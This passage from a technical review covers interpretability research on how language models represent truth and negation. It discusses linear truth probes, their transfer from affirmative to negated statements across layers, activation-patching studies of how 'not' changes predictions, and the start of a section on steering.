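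A difference-in-means probe also points along **t**_G when it is trained on balanced data, so TTPD's small lead over it must come mainly from the adjustable cut-off. Logistic regression did worse on the role-play replies because its direction separated lies from truthful replies less well, with an AUROC of about 0.86 against about 1.00 for **t**_G. The choice of training data therefore matters more for recognising truth than splitting the signal into two directions. The split is more useful for explaining why probes trained without negated statements fail.

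### When a probe for affirmative statements transfers

A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along **t**_G + **t**_P. With the dataset averages removed, it gives a negated statement the score *τ*(|**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|²), regardless of the angle between the two directions. The probe therefore transfers to negated statements when **t**_G is longer, performs at chance when the lengths are equal, and reverses true and false when **t**_P is longer.

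How far the AUROC moves from 0.5 depends on how much individual statements scatter. Suppose the scores of true statements and of false statements each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Then

AUROC on negated statements = Φ(√2 (|**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|²) / *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the scatter is small, even a modest difference in length pushes the AUROC close to 0 or 1. A probe can thus go from complete inversion to good transfer within a few layers, although the directions themselves change gradually.

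Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran a check on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The dot product of **t**_A and **t**_N equals |**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|², so the cosine between them is negative whenever **t**_P is longer than **t**_G. Vicidomini measured it at −0.415. A direction fitted to affirmative statements should therefore tend to rank false negated statements above true ones, and it did. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while **t**_G scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

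The size of the effect fits less well. If **t**_A and **t**_N were equally long and the scatter were the same for both kinds of statement, an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements would imply about 0.19 on negated ones under the formula. The measured inversion was stronger, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. The result comes from one model in an independent researcher's preprint, but Vicidomini chose the layer using only affirmative statements, so it was not selected for how strong the inversion looked.

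### A layer-by-layer test in Llama-3.1-8B

Bürger and colleagues examined one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a logistic regression probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families. They focused on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and is closely related to the main model Bürger and colleagues studied.

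Their probe for affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but it transferred well in the middle layers. They also measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along each of the two directions.

| Layer | Share along **t**_P | Share along **t**_G | Prediction for negated statements | Measured transfer |
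|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | inverted | AUROC about 0 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | AUROC about 0.5 | recovering after the inversion in layers 4 to 10 |
| 16 | lower and falling | higher | transfers | good in the middle layers |

The predictions treat variance shares as squared lengths. If the directions are perpendicular, the gap between true and false negated statements at layer 7 is (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58 times the gap for affirmative statements. If the probe's AUROC on affirmative statements is 0.999 and the scatter is the same for both kinds of statement, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.04 for negated statements, close to what Poulis and colleagues found. At layer 12, the gap between true and false negated statements vanishes.

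Poulis and colleagues instead call **t**_P a polarity direction and conclude that probes on early layers capture surface features, such as polarity, because the model has not yet computed truth. But polarity does not vary in the training data when a probe is trained only on affirmative statements. A direction that recorded only the presence of "not" would score 0.5 on both affirmative and negated statements.

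A probe that scores near 1 on one kind of statement and near 0 on the other must be using information about which cities belong in which countries. Core truth seems to appear early and truth value later, once the model has combined core truth with the "not". The early signal could also be association, which nearly coincides with core truth for cities. The readers in Fischler and colleagues' study may have followed a similar order, as an early brain response tracked core truth.

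### How well variance shares stand in for lengths

If **t**_G and **t**_P are perpendicular, and topic-specific signals are small, the ratio of the shares equals the ratio of the squared lengths. If they meet at an angle *φ*, each direction also picks up some of the other's variance, which brings the shares closer together. The approximation gives

share of **t**_G − share of **t**_P = sin²*φ* × (|**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|²) / total truth-related variance

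Since sin²*φ* is never negative, the longer direction still has the larger share. The shares therefore predict whether a difference-in-means probe will invert, though they may understate how much the lengths differ. The understatement should be small at layer 12, because two perpendicular components closely matched the two directions in Bürger and colleagues' model.

A larger problem is that Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives more weight to directions in which activations scatter little, because small differences are more reliable there. To a first approximation the same derivation applies, but with each length measured relative to the scatter along its direction. A short **t**_G could then influence the probe more than a longer **t**_P if activations scatter much less along **t**_G, and this would not be visible in the variance shares.

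*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this matters in practice. They trained probes on several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested how well the angle between two probes predicts one probe's AUROC on the other's data. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in AUROC, while a version weighted by how much the test activations vary in each direction explained 98%. The shares in Llama-3.1-8B are therefore good evidence about layer 7, where **t**_P has almost four times the share of **t**_G, but poor evidence about the exact layer at which transfer begins.

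### A universal structure or a passing stage

Bürger and colleagues regard the two-dimensional subspace as universal, having found it in LLaMA3-8B with and without instruction tuning, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-27B. Poulis and colleagues argue in reply that it reflects a transition in the model's processing that happens to be under way at layer 12. In their sweep, **t**_P dominates before that layer and **t**_G after it. Probes from different late layers also point in similar directions, while those from early layers do not, as one would expect if the model were settling on a stable representation.

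The two views are less opposed than they sound, because Bürger and colleagues compared models and topics, while Poulis and colleagues compared layers. Every model could pass through a stage where it has only partly combined core truth with negation. The layers that Bürger and colleagues used, from 12 in LLaMA3-8B to about 20 in Gemma-2-27B, would then be at that stage.

Bürger and colleagues chose the layer where the averages of true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the scatter. In their model, the squared distance of each average from the centre is |**t**_G + **t**_P|² for affirmative statements and |**t**_G − **t**_P|² for negated ones. The mean of the two is |**t**_G|² + |**t**_P|². A longer **t**_P therefore increases the measured separation as much as a longer **t**_G does, so the method favours layers where both are present.

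Bao and colleagues used the same criterion and also chose layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. If **t**_G and **t**_P are about equally long at that layer, small differences between topics would determine whether each topic falls above or below 0.5, which fits their success on four of six topics. Their failure on all six topics in Llama-2-7B is harder to interpret, because that model may never represent truth value consistently, or it may do so a few layers after the one they chose.

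Probes also tend to work better at deeper layers when statements are more complex. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probes trained on affirmative and negated statements generalised best to unseen datasets, including ones with "and" and "or", at layer 16 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, two layers deeper than the peak for simple statements. In Gemma-2-9B, TTPD reached a similar plateau from layer 21 onwards, while ordinary logistic regression fluctuated.

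The evidence for a temporary stage in Llama-3.1-8B is strong, because the variance shares and the probe transfer were measured separately and change in the same order. The timing is unlikely to be the same in every model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, **t**_P was still the longer direction at layer 14 of 28, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B, **t**_G was already longer at layer 16 of 32.

The share of core truth can fall because **t**_P shrinks or because **t**_G grows, so a falling share doesn't show that core truth disappears. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the core-truth component stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. Comparing the length of **t**_P across layers, rather than its share, would show whether it shrinks.

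### Instructions to judge correctness

All the results so far come from statements presented on their own. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activations at the end of the prompt. Probes trained on these activations pointed in quite different directions from probes trained on bare statements, and the two were almost perpendicular for simple facts, negated facts and conjunctions. Probes trained with differently worded requests for a judgement were closely aligned with one another.

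Performance also fell sharply at certain layers when Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and tested them on the versions with the question. This happened for both affirmative and negated facts.

Replacing the prompt's final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Removing "Answer:", so that the prompt ended with the statement, brought the directions back close to those for bare statements, even though the question was still there. The question alone is therefore not enough to cause the shift, which appears when the model has more text to process after the statement and is in a position to answer.

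Some of the shift occurs even when the prompt doesn't ask the model to judge truth. Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with "Read the following sentence" or with the nonsense string "Green table running bright", keeping "Answer:" at the end. These prompts also moved the directions, though less than a request to judge correctness did.

Only the requests for a judgement clearly improved transfer between tasks. Without them, a probe trained at layer 25 on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on affirmative, negated and conjoined facts, and one trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly. With them, the first probe's average rose to 1.0 and the second's to 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in probes trained on counting tasks.

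Asking for a judgement evidently changes how the model represents truth at the end of the prompt. But these comparisons use whole probes, so they cannot show whether the request lengthens **t**_G, shortens **t**_P or rotates both. Nearly perpendicular probes may also be less different than they look, because Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer poorly. To find out which direction matters for a model's answers, a researcher would need to refit **t**_G and **t**_P on the prompt that produces those answers.

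### Statements that take several steps to check

"Paris is not in Australia" requires one fact and one reversal. Poulis and colleagues tested what happens when a statement takes more work. At layer 25 they measured how much of the activations' variance lay along a probe trained on each kind of statement:

| What the statement requires | Example | Variance along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
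| One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Counting among two cities | Exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France | 3.3% |
| Counting among five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
| Two counts among six cities | Exactly 2 of six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | 1.1% |
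| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Probes for the first four kinds were almost perfect by the early to middle layers. Truth directions for arithmetic and for the longer counts emerged much later, and some never became reliable. Counting among two cities is probably easy because the model can check each city separately without keeping a count. With three cities, the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the same task dropped from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and longer lists lowered it only a little further.

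Probes also transferred poorly across the same boundary. A probe trained on two-city counts scored 0.57 on five-city counts, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city counts. Probes trained on one arithmetic operation did worse on two operations and worse still on three. Training on two operations did not help much, since the AUROC on three stayed below 0.65.

The table also shows that the share of variance the probe captures indicates little about how well true and false statements separate. Separation depends on the size of the gap between the two groups relative to their scatter along the same direction. True and false sums with one operation separate clearly at layer 25, although the probe captures only 1.0% of the variance. For counts among five cities, it captures slightly more, yet the two groups overlap heavily.

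Poulis and colleagues argue that the model can do the five-city task, because a probe trained on it reaches an AUROC of 0.82, and that the failure therefore comes from the lack of a common direction. This inference is shaky because a model that counts correctly only some of the time could also produce that score, and they did not check what the model answers. The harder statements are also longer, and all four models are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. If the model has not worked out whether a count is right by the end of the statement, it has no core truth for a negation to reverse, and a failed probe then provides no evidence about how it handles "not".

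### Whether the general truth direction is a mixture

Even for simple facts, **t**_G may not correspond to any single feature of the model. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked Bürger whether it could be a combination of other features, such as one that rises with truth in English and falls with truth in French.

Let *q* be +1 for English and −1 for French, and suppose the activations contain the terms *τ* **u** and *τq* **v**. In English-only data *q* is always +1, so least squares merges the two terms and gives **u** + **v** as the general direction. On French statements the second term would change sign, and a classifier built on the sum could fail or invert, just as a probe trained only on affirmative statements does on negated ones.

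In a reply collected on LessWrong under *All of Lennart Buerger's Comments + Replies*, Bürger conceded that he could not rule this out, because nobody can test every change in the data. **t**_G was fitted to simple statements on a few topics, and the statements all ended in a full stop. He pointed out that it also works on new topics, new types of statement, other final punctuation and the role-play lies, which he considered a particularly large change. He also doubted whether elementary features exist.

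The German statements nearly test the commenter's example. TTPD was only a few percentage points less accurate on them than on their English counterparts, so a large term that reverses with the language seems unlikely, at least for German. Other properties that never varied in the training data remain untested.

The model might instead have one truth feature for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, with **t**_G being only their average. The pairs **t**_A, **t**_N and **t**_G, **t**_P span the same plane, so a good fit in that plane doesn't show which pair the model uses. Bürger and colleagues prefer **t**_G and **t**_P because of the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Neither kind contains "not", so if the model treated them as ordinary affirmative statements, the true and false ones should separate along **t**_A. They separated along **t**_G but not along **t**_P,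 and TTPD classified 98% and 99% of them correctly without training on any number comparisons.

Bürger and colleagues take this to mean that the model sometimes treats a statement as neither affirmative nor negated. Another explanation is that **t**_P responds to how closely the things in a statement are associated. Paris is associated with France in a way that ninety-five is not with eighty-eight, so an association feature would not respond to number comparisons. False statements about closely associated things, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", would help distinguish the two explanations.

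Results from Ying and colleagues strengthen the commenter's objection. They trained a probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. The first five directions found this way are mutually perpendicular, yet each was highly accurate across all these kinds. If truth had a single general direction, removing it should have left much less for later probes to detect. However, removing an imperfect estimate of that direction would leave part of it behind, and they acknowledge that their procedure is not ideal for erasing a concept. They suggest that a general direction may be a superposition of narrower ones, each tied to a particular kind of truth.

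The negation result would still hold if **t**_G were a mixture. If every component of **t**_G reverses when "not" reverses the truth value, their sum does too, and it still differs from core truth. But the direction could be unreliable on text that differs from the training statements in some other way, because a component that depends on that difference could change sign without any negation.

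## Tracing how "not" changes the computation

To learn whether a model uses the information that "not" adds, a researcher has to change the model's activations and see how the output changes, because probes cannot show this. The usual method is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two matched prompts, one with "not" and one without, and copies some activations from one run into the other. If copying a layer's activations from the affirmative run into the negated run makes the model answer as if "not" were absent, the output depended on information about the negation in that layer. Ablation is similar, but it switches off part of the model instead of replacing its activations.

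Most patching studies of negation have the model complete a sentence or answer a question, whereas the probing experiments used finished statements that are true or false, such as "Paris is not in France." A prompt like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" has no truth value until the model adds a word. These patching studies therefore show how "not" changes the model's next word, which is only indirect evidence about how the model represents truth.

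### Two ways to rule out "frog"

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions like the one about amphibians, each in four wordings, for *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026). Each negated prompt is paired with an affirmative one ("An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a"), and each pair has two candidate answers. In this pair, "dog" fits the negated prompt and "frog" fits the affirmative one. The researchers tested six base models, meaning models trained only to predict text, and traced the computation in two, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

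A model can recall many facts by adding up separate contributions. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely. "Not" can't work this way because it can go with any concept and doesn't make any particular answer more likely by itself, so the model has to combine it with the concept being negated, such as "amphibian".

The model could do that in two obvious ways. Under the suppression hypothesis, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", perhaps something close to "mammal", which then raises the score of "dog".

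The output alone can't show whether suppression or construction is the right explanation. Let Δ be the model's logit for "dog" minus its logit for "frog", where logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Suppression increases Δ by lowering the logit for "frog", construction increases it by raising the logit for "dog", and a model could do both.

### From "not" to the next word

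Information about "not" must first reach the word it negates. Zhou and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the negated phrase, reduced them to two dimensions, and trained a linear classifier to separate negated prompts from affirmative ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was almost perfect by layer 4 of 32. This is still probing, so it shows only that the information arrives early.

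The negation also has to reach the last token of the prompt to affect the next word. To find where this happens, Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention output at the last token in a few neighbouring layers with the corresponding output from the affirmative prompt. They counted how often this switched the higher score from the "dog" kind of answer to the "frog" kind.

They also used an ablation they call attention sink, in which the last token can attend only to itself and to the uninformative first token of the prompt. This blocks information from the words in between. The intervention is fairly mild because those two positions already receive 64% to 80% of the last token's attention on average. Both methods pointed to the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

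They used the logit lens to read the attention outputs at that point. This method applies the model's final conversion from activations to word scores to an intermediate result, showing which words that result favours and disfavours. When "not" negated "gas", the attention outputs favoured "solid". For "in Asia", the outputs favoured "America", and for "located near the ocean", "inland". The outputs also disfavoured some words for the negated concept, such as "Europeans" when the concept was Europe.

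Another language model then labelled the ten most favoured words at each of nine layers. In more than 80% of the negated prompts, it found at least one word related to "not Y", where Y is the negated concept. It did the same for the most disfavoured words and found at least one related to Y in just over 30% of the prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14.

The small networks in roughly layers 17 to 25 then turn the constructed concept into particular answers. Zhou and colleagues examined these networks with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features from a very large set. For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one feature at layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". They checked about 20 prompts by hand and found similar features for eight.

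Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction is the more prominent. The evidence that construction occurs is good, but the comparison of 80% with 30% probably overstates the difference. Far more words are related to "not in Asia" than to "in Asia", and checking ten words at each of nine layers gives many chances to find one. The same count for affirmative prompts would show how often such words appear without negation. The bottom of a logit-lens list may also be harder to interpret, since the words that the autoencoder features disfavoured were mostly uninterpretable.

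The conclusion also goes further than the causal evidence. Patching shows that the attention output around layer 14 affects the answer, but it replaces the whole output, so it can't separate the effect of whatever favours "solid" from that of whatever disfavours "gas". Removing each part separately would show how much each contributes.

### Late attention that favours the associated word

Despite this machinery, models often complete negated prompts incorrectly, for example by naming a bird as an animal that cannot fly. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if the right candidate gets the higher score. By that measure, the models were right on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only about half of the negated ones.

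This doesn't mean the models ignored "not". A second measure, sensitivity, is the share of prompt pairs in which Δ is higher for the negated prompt than for the affirmative one. If Δ rises from −6 to −1, the model has responded to the negation but still scores "frog" above "dog". Sensitivity was between 95% and 98% in all six models. Some of this effect may come from "indeed", which could strengthen "frog" in the affirmative prompts, but that one word is unlikely to explain nearly all of it.

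The cause of many errors turned out to be attention in the later layers, which raises the score of the word most associated with the negated concept. Zhou and colleagues applied the attention-sink ablation to every layer from a chosen one onwards:

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Negated accuracy after ablation | Ablated from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
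| Mistral-7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |

Accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level by the layer where the ablation starts, so later attention adds little to it. Zhou and colleagues instead blocked attention in a narrow band of layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on negated prompts rose when the band was around layer 17 and hardly changed when it was much later in the model. The harmful attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention) therefore seem to come just after the layers that bring in the negation.

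An accuracy near 50% could also mean the models were guessing. To check, Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2 saved during its training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on and then recovered, which suggests the model first learned a bias towards the associated word and later partly overcame it.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' failures to these late shortcuts and say that the models have an underlying ability to process negation. The ablation only partly supports this. It removes 17.3 of the 49.5 percentage points of error in Llama-3.1-8B, or about a third, and less than a fifth of the error in the Qwen models, so most of the errors must have another source. These reductions are also slightly inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts.

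These results help answer the question that Ettinger's experiment on BERT left open. These newer models usually register the "not", even when they produce the associated word.

### Questions about facts

The amphibian prompts state the negated concept, but "What is not the capital of Spain?" requires the model to recall the answer to exclude, Madrid. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a 2026 study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3, found that in this kind of recall the negation first combines with information about the relation, such as being the capital of something, and moves to the final position in the middle-to-late layers. The model then shifts away from the original answer, partly because the final position attends less to the subject, here "Spain". The study found no separate switch late in the model that flips the answer.

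Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe the same process in more detail in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing question sets by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When a model had answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it gave a different answer to the negated one. Depending on the model, it repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, including about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In some of these cases, the model may have reasonably read the negated question as a mistake, since people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain.

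To trace the route, Yoon and colleagues concentrated on Gemma 3-12B, which has 48 layers, and on negated prompts that it handled correctly. They replaced only the part of the attention output that travels from one group of words to another. If *g* is the log probability of the new answer minus that of the original answer, the effect of a patch on a negated prompt is

(*g* without the patch − *g* with the patch) / (*g* without the patch − *g* on the original prompt)

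A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully undid the negation.

| Route | Layers with the largest effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| From "not" to the relation words ("the capital of") | 8 to 11 | 15.1% |
| From the relation words to the final token | 22 to 25 | 21.9% |
| From the subject ("Spain") to the final token | 28 to 31 | 15.6% |
| From "not" directly to the final token | – | 1.3% |

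The near absence of a direct route agrees with *How Language Models Compute Negation*. The percentages come from separate experiments and can overlap, so their sum doesn't describe a complete circuit. Words outside these groups also passed the negation on to the final token, with as large an effect as the relation words.

By layer 22, negation shifts the final token's activations in a similar direction whatever the question. The shifts for individual prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the mean shift. Subtracting the mean shift around layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. So much of the negation signal at this stage is a general one that the answer should change, and later layers have to compute a different answer.

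Yoon and colleagues identify three changes in those later layers. Some attention heads read less from the subject, some read more from the relation words and so favour answers of the right kind, and certain neurons in the small networks favour particular alternatives. For example, one head at layer 31 normally gives 36.3% of its attention to the subject, but 8.6% when the model handles the negation successfully. The information at "Spain" is mostly unchanged, but the final position reads less of it.

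The neurons tend to favour the same alternative whatever the original answer was. For capitals this might be Paris, which is a correct answer to a negated question about Spain but not to one about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and question set, models changed their answer less often when the original was also the answer they gave most often to negated questions. So these neurons promote something closer to "a capital city, probably Paris" than to "not Madrid".

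Models also repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues argue that the opposite should happen if a model used the original answer to determine what to exclude, because higher confidence in that answer should make it easier to exclude. They propose that the model suppresses the original answer, but sometimes too weakly. In failed cases, the head at layer 31 still reduced its attention to the subject, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

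Yoon and colleagues' interventions on failed cases, however, suggest that promoting an alternative matters more than withdrawing support from the original answer, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues found. Removing everything that the selected heads took from the subject still left the original answer in place 94.9% of the time. Doubling the change in the selected neurons lowered this to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it only to 57.6%. The comparison isn't conclusive, because they selected 256 neurons but only five heads, and some of those neurons could have worked by lowering the original answer's score.

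A training experiment supports the broader claim that the model changes its scores in the right direction but not by enough. Yoon and colleagues computed the change that "not" makes to the model's scores for the next token, multiplied it until an alternative clearly scored highest, and trained Gemma 3-12B to produce the result. Training on one set of questions raised the rate of changed answers on the other five sets from 46.9% to 85.0%, and nearly all the new answers were of the right kind. DPO, a standard preference-training method, reached 99.2%, but almost half of its changed answers were of the wrong kind.

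### Comparing polarities only when the events match

The examples about capitals and amphibians don't directly show whether a model works out if a negated statement is true. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. Its prompts contain one or three assumptions and a claim, and the model has to choose T if the claim must be true, F if it must be false, or U if the assumptions don't settle it.

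Suppose the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA". The claim "John visited PlaceA" is then false, and "John did not visit PlaceA" is true. The claim "John visited PlaceB" is undetermined with or without "not", so a model that only counted negations would get it wrong.

Doan and colleagues propose that models treat these as two separate questions. Let *m* be 1 if the assumption and the claim describe the same event and 0 if they don't. Let *p*ₐ and *p*꜀ be the polarities of the assumption and the claim, and let *ρ* = *p*ₐ × *p*꜀, which is +1 when they agree. The answer depends on

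*m* × *ρ*

with +1 giving T, −1 giving F and 0 giving U. The match acts as a gate, because polarity affects the answer only when *m* is 1.

When the events match, this is the equation *τ* = *c* × *p* with the core truth taken from the text. The reader learns from the assumption whether John visited PlaceA, so *p*ₐ is the core truth of the claim and *ρ* is its truth value given the assumption. The names and places are arbitrary, so the model can't rely on an association like the one between Paris and France.

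Of seven models, only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B did the task reliably. Two others, including Llama 3.1 8B, answered T almost every time. Doan and colleagues traced the computation in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. With three assumptions in the prompt, adding or removing "not" in the matching assumption changed Qwen3-8B's score difference between T and F by 14.29 on average, compared with 0.39 for an irrelevant assumption.

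To look inside the models, they used Distributed Alignment Search, a method that learns which part of an activation to copy between prompts. It finds a small set of directions such that replacing the activation's components along them has the effect a hypothesis predicts. For *ρ*, copying the components from a prompt with a different value should turn T into F and leave everything else alone. The table gives how often this worked in Qwen3-8B, on whichever of several control tests went worst:

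| Variable | At the end of the claim | Where the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 70.2% | 15.3% |
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Whether the polarities agree (*ρ*) | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Whether the events match (*m*) | 90.7% | 62.9% |

By the time the model answers, neither polarity is usable on its own any longer, but whether the two agree still is, as expected if the model had combined them. Scrambling the *ρ* components also reduced accuracy far more than scrambling the same number of random directions, so the model depends on those components.

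The two variables also have different effects on natural text. Doan and colleagues reused the learned directions on sentence pairs from MNLI, a collection of human-written inference problems. Across the two models, copying *m* moved answers between U and a definite verdict in 64% to 89% of cases, while copying *ρ* did so in only 5% to 14%. Copying an opposite value of *ρ* reversed the preference between T and F in at least 85% of cases. This is the best causal evidence so far that a model can handle what a sentence is about separately from whether the sentence affirms or denies it. However, two sentences share "content" here only if their subject, verb and object match exactly, which is narrower than sharing a topic in the ordinary sense.

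The search for the *ρ* directions used only "did not", but the directions also worked for "never" and "failed to", so they don't depend on the word "not". However, when the events match, *ρ* always determines whether the answer is T or F, so the experiment can't distinguish directions that hold *ρ* from directions that hold the model's decision about what to answer.

It is also unclear whether the model computes *ρ* when the events don't match, since it then has no need to compare polarities. Doan and colleagues copied the *ρ* components from prompts without a match into prompts with one. If these components meant the same thing in both, copying an equal value should have left the answer unchanged, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. The training may partly explain this, since it included such copies only when the right result was a reversal.

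This complicates the most direct test of the gate. Doan and colleagues took a prompt whose events didn't match and copied into it *m* from a matching prompt and *ρ* from another non-matching prompt. With both copied, Qwen3-8B gave the predicted verdict in 92.3% of cases where that verdict was F and 98.5% where it was T. Copying only one produced the predicted verdict in at most 2.8% of cases. This shows that *m* and *ρ* interact, but Doan and colleagues don't claim that the model literally multiplies them.

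### Studies of GPT-2 and of made-up words

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) used 12,000 matched pairs to look for negation in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Patching pointed to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Their conclusions about what these heads do depend on their score, the log probability of a target word after the affirmative text minus its log probability after the negated text.

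A positive score means that "not" made the target word less likely, which is usually what it should do, but Al Mofael and colleagues count it as a failure. For sentences about capital cities, they report a failure rate of 100% with an average score of 2.04, which means the target word was typically about eight times less likely after the negation.

Switching off the heads in the negated run raised the score, so the heads had been supporting the target word despite the "not". That resembles the shortcut attention in larger models. But copying in the heads' activations from the affirmative run raised the score further, although one would expect this to bring the target word back and lower the score. On a set of more natural sentences, switching the heads off lowered the score only slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755. The location of the heads is therefore more believable than any account of what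 they do.

GPT-2 Small may also be too weak for the purpose. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues found that it scored close to chance on artificial logic tasks, apparently relying on which words were present. They turned to Gemma-2-27B and wrote problems with made-up words, so that the model could not use familiar word associations as a shortcut. A small set of sparse-autoencoder features at layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and changing these features reversed the model's logical conclusions. Ablating features in early layers weakened later ones by about 40%. This is a workshop paper about a single model, so it needs replication, but the features' response to several forms of negation agrees with what Doan and colleagues found for "failed to".

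### Whether the negated concept survives

The studies agree on the order of events better than on what happens to the negated concept:

| Study and model | Where negation appears first | Where it affects the answer | What happens to the negated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | at the negated word, by layer 4 of 32 | around layer 14 | an alternative largely replaces it, but later attention can bring it back |
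| *How Language Models Compute Negation*, Gemma-3 and Qwen3 | in the relation | middle-to-late layers | the final position attends less to the subject |
| Yoon and colleagues, Gemma 3-12B | at the relation words, layers 8 to 11 of 48 | layers 22 to 25 | it stays at the subject, but the final position reads less of it |
| Doan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | in the two polarities, at the end of the claim | once the polarities are combined, around layer 18 of 36 | the event remains available for matching |

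In each case, the model attaches "not" to something in the sentence before the negation affects the answer, near the middle of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is also roughly where truth probes trained on affirmative statements begin to transfer to negated ones. The two findings may be related, but the prompts differ, and nobody has yet patched the truth directions and these attention outputs in the same experiment.

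Findings about the negated concept probably disagree largely because the prompts differ. "Not a gas" leaves only a few possibilities, so the model can build a compact substitute such as "solid". "Not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities, so there is no such substitute, and the model defaults to a city it tends to produce anyway. When the task is to compare a claim with an assumption, replacing the negated event would be a mistake, because the model needs it to determine whether the two sentences are about the same thing.

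"Replaced" also describes only the final position. Information about amphibians can remain at the word "amphibian" while the representation at the last token moves towards "mammal". A probe at the end of the prompt could therefore detect the alternative concept even though a probe at the negated word still detects the original, which would lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

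## Steering along truth, negation and concept directions

Activation patching needs a matched prompt to copy from. Steering doesn't. A researcher takes a direction **d**, usually the average activation for one kind of text minus the average for another, and adds it to the activation **a** while the model runs:

**a**′ = **a** + *α* **d**

The number *α* sets the strength of the steering, and a negative *α* steers the opposite way. If the output changes as expected, later layers must respond to something along that direction.

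It is harder to tell what kind of change steering has caused. Suppose a researcher steers a model with a direction meant to represent the claim that Paris is in Australia. The model might write more about Australia without placing Paris there. It might place Paris in Australia after previously denying that it was there. Or it might answer "true" more often to any statement, including "Paris is not in Australia". Only the second is a change in what the model claims about Paris, but most steering studies measure one of the other two, or a mixture.

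### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

Marks and Tegmark steered the LLaMA-2 models in 2023, after using patching to decide where to steer. They gave the model some labelled statements followed by a false one ("The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:"), then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Three positions affected the answer: the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the activations already encoded the answer. They steered at the end of the statement, where the activations seemed to hold information about the statement as a whole.

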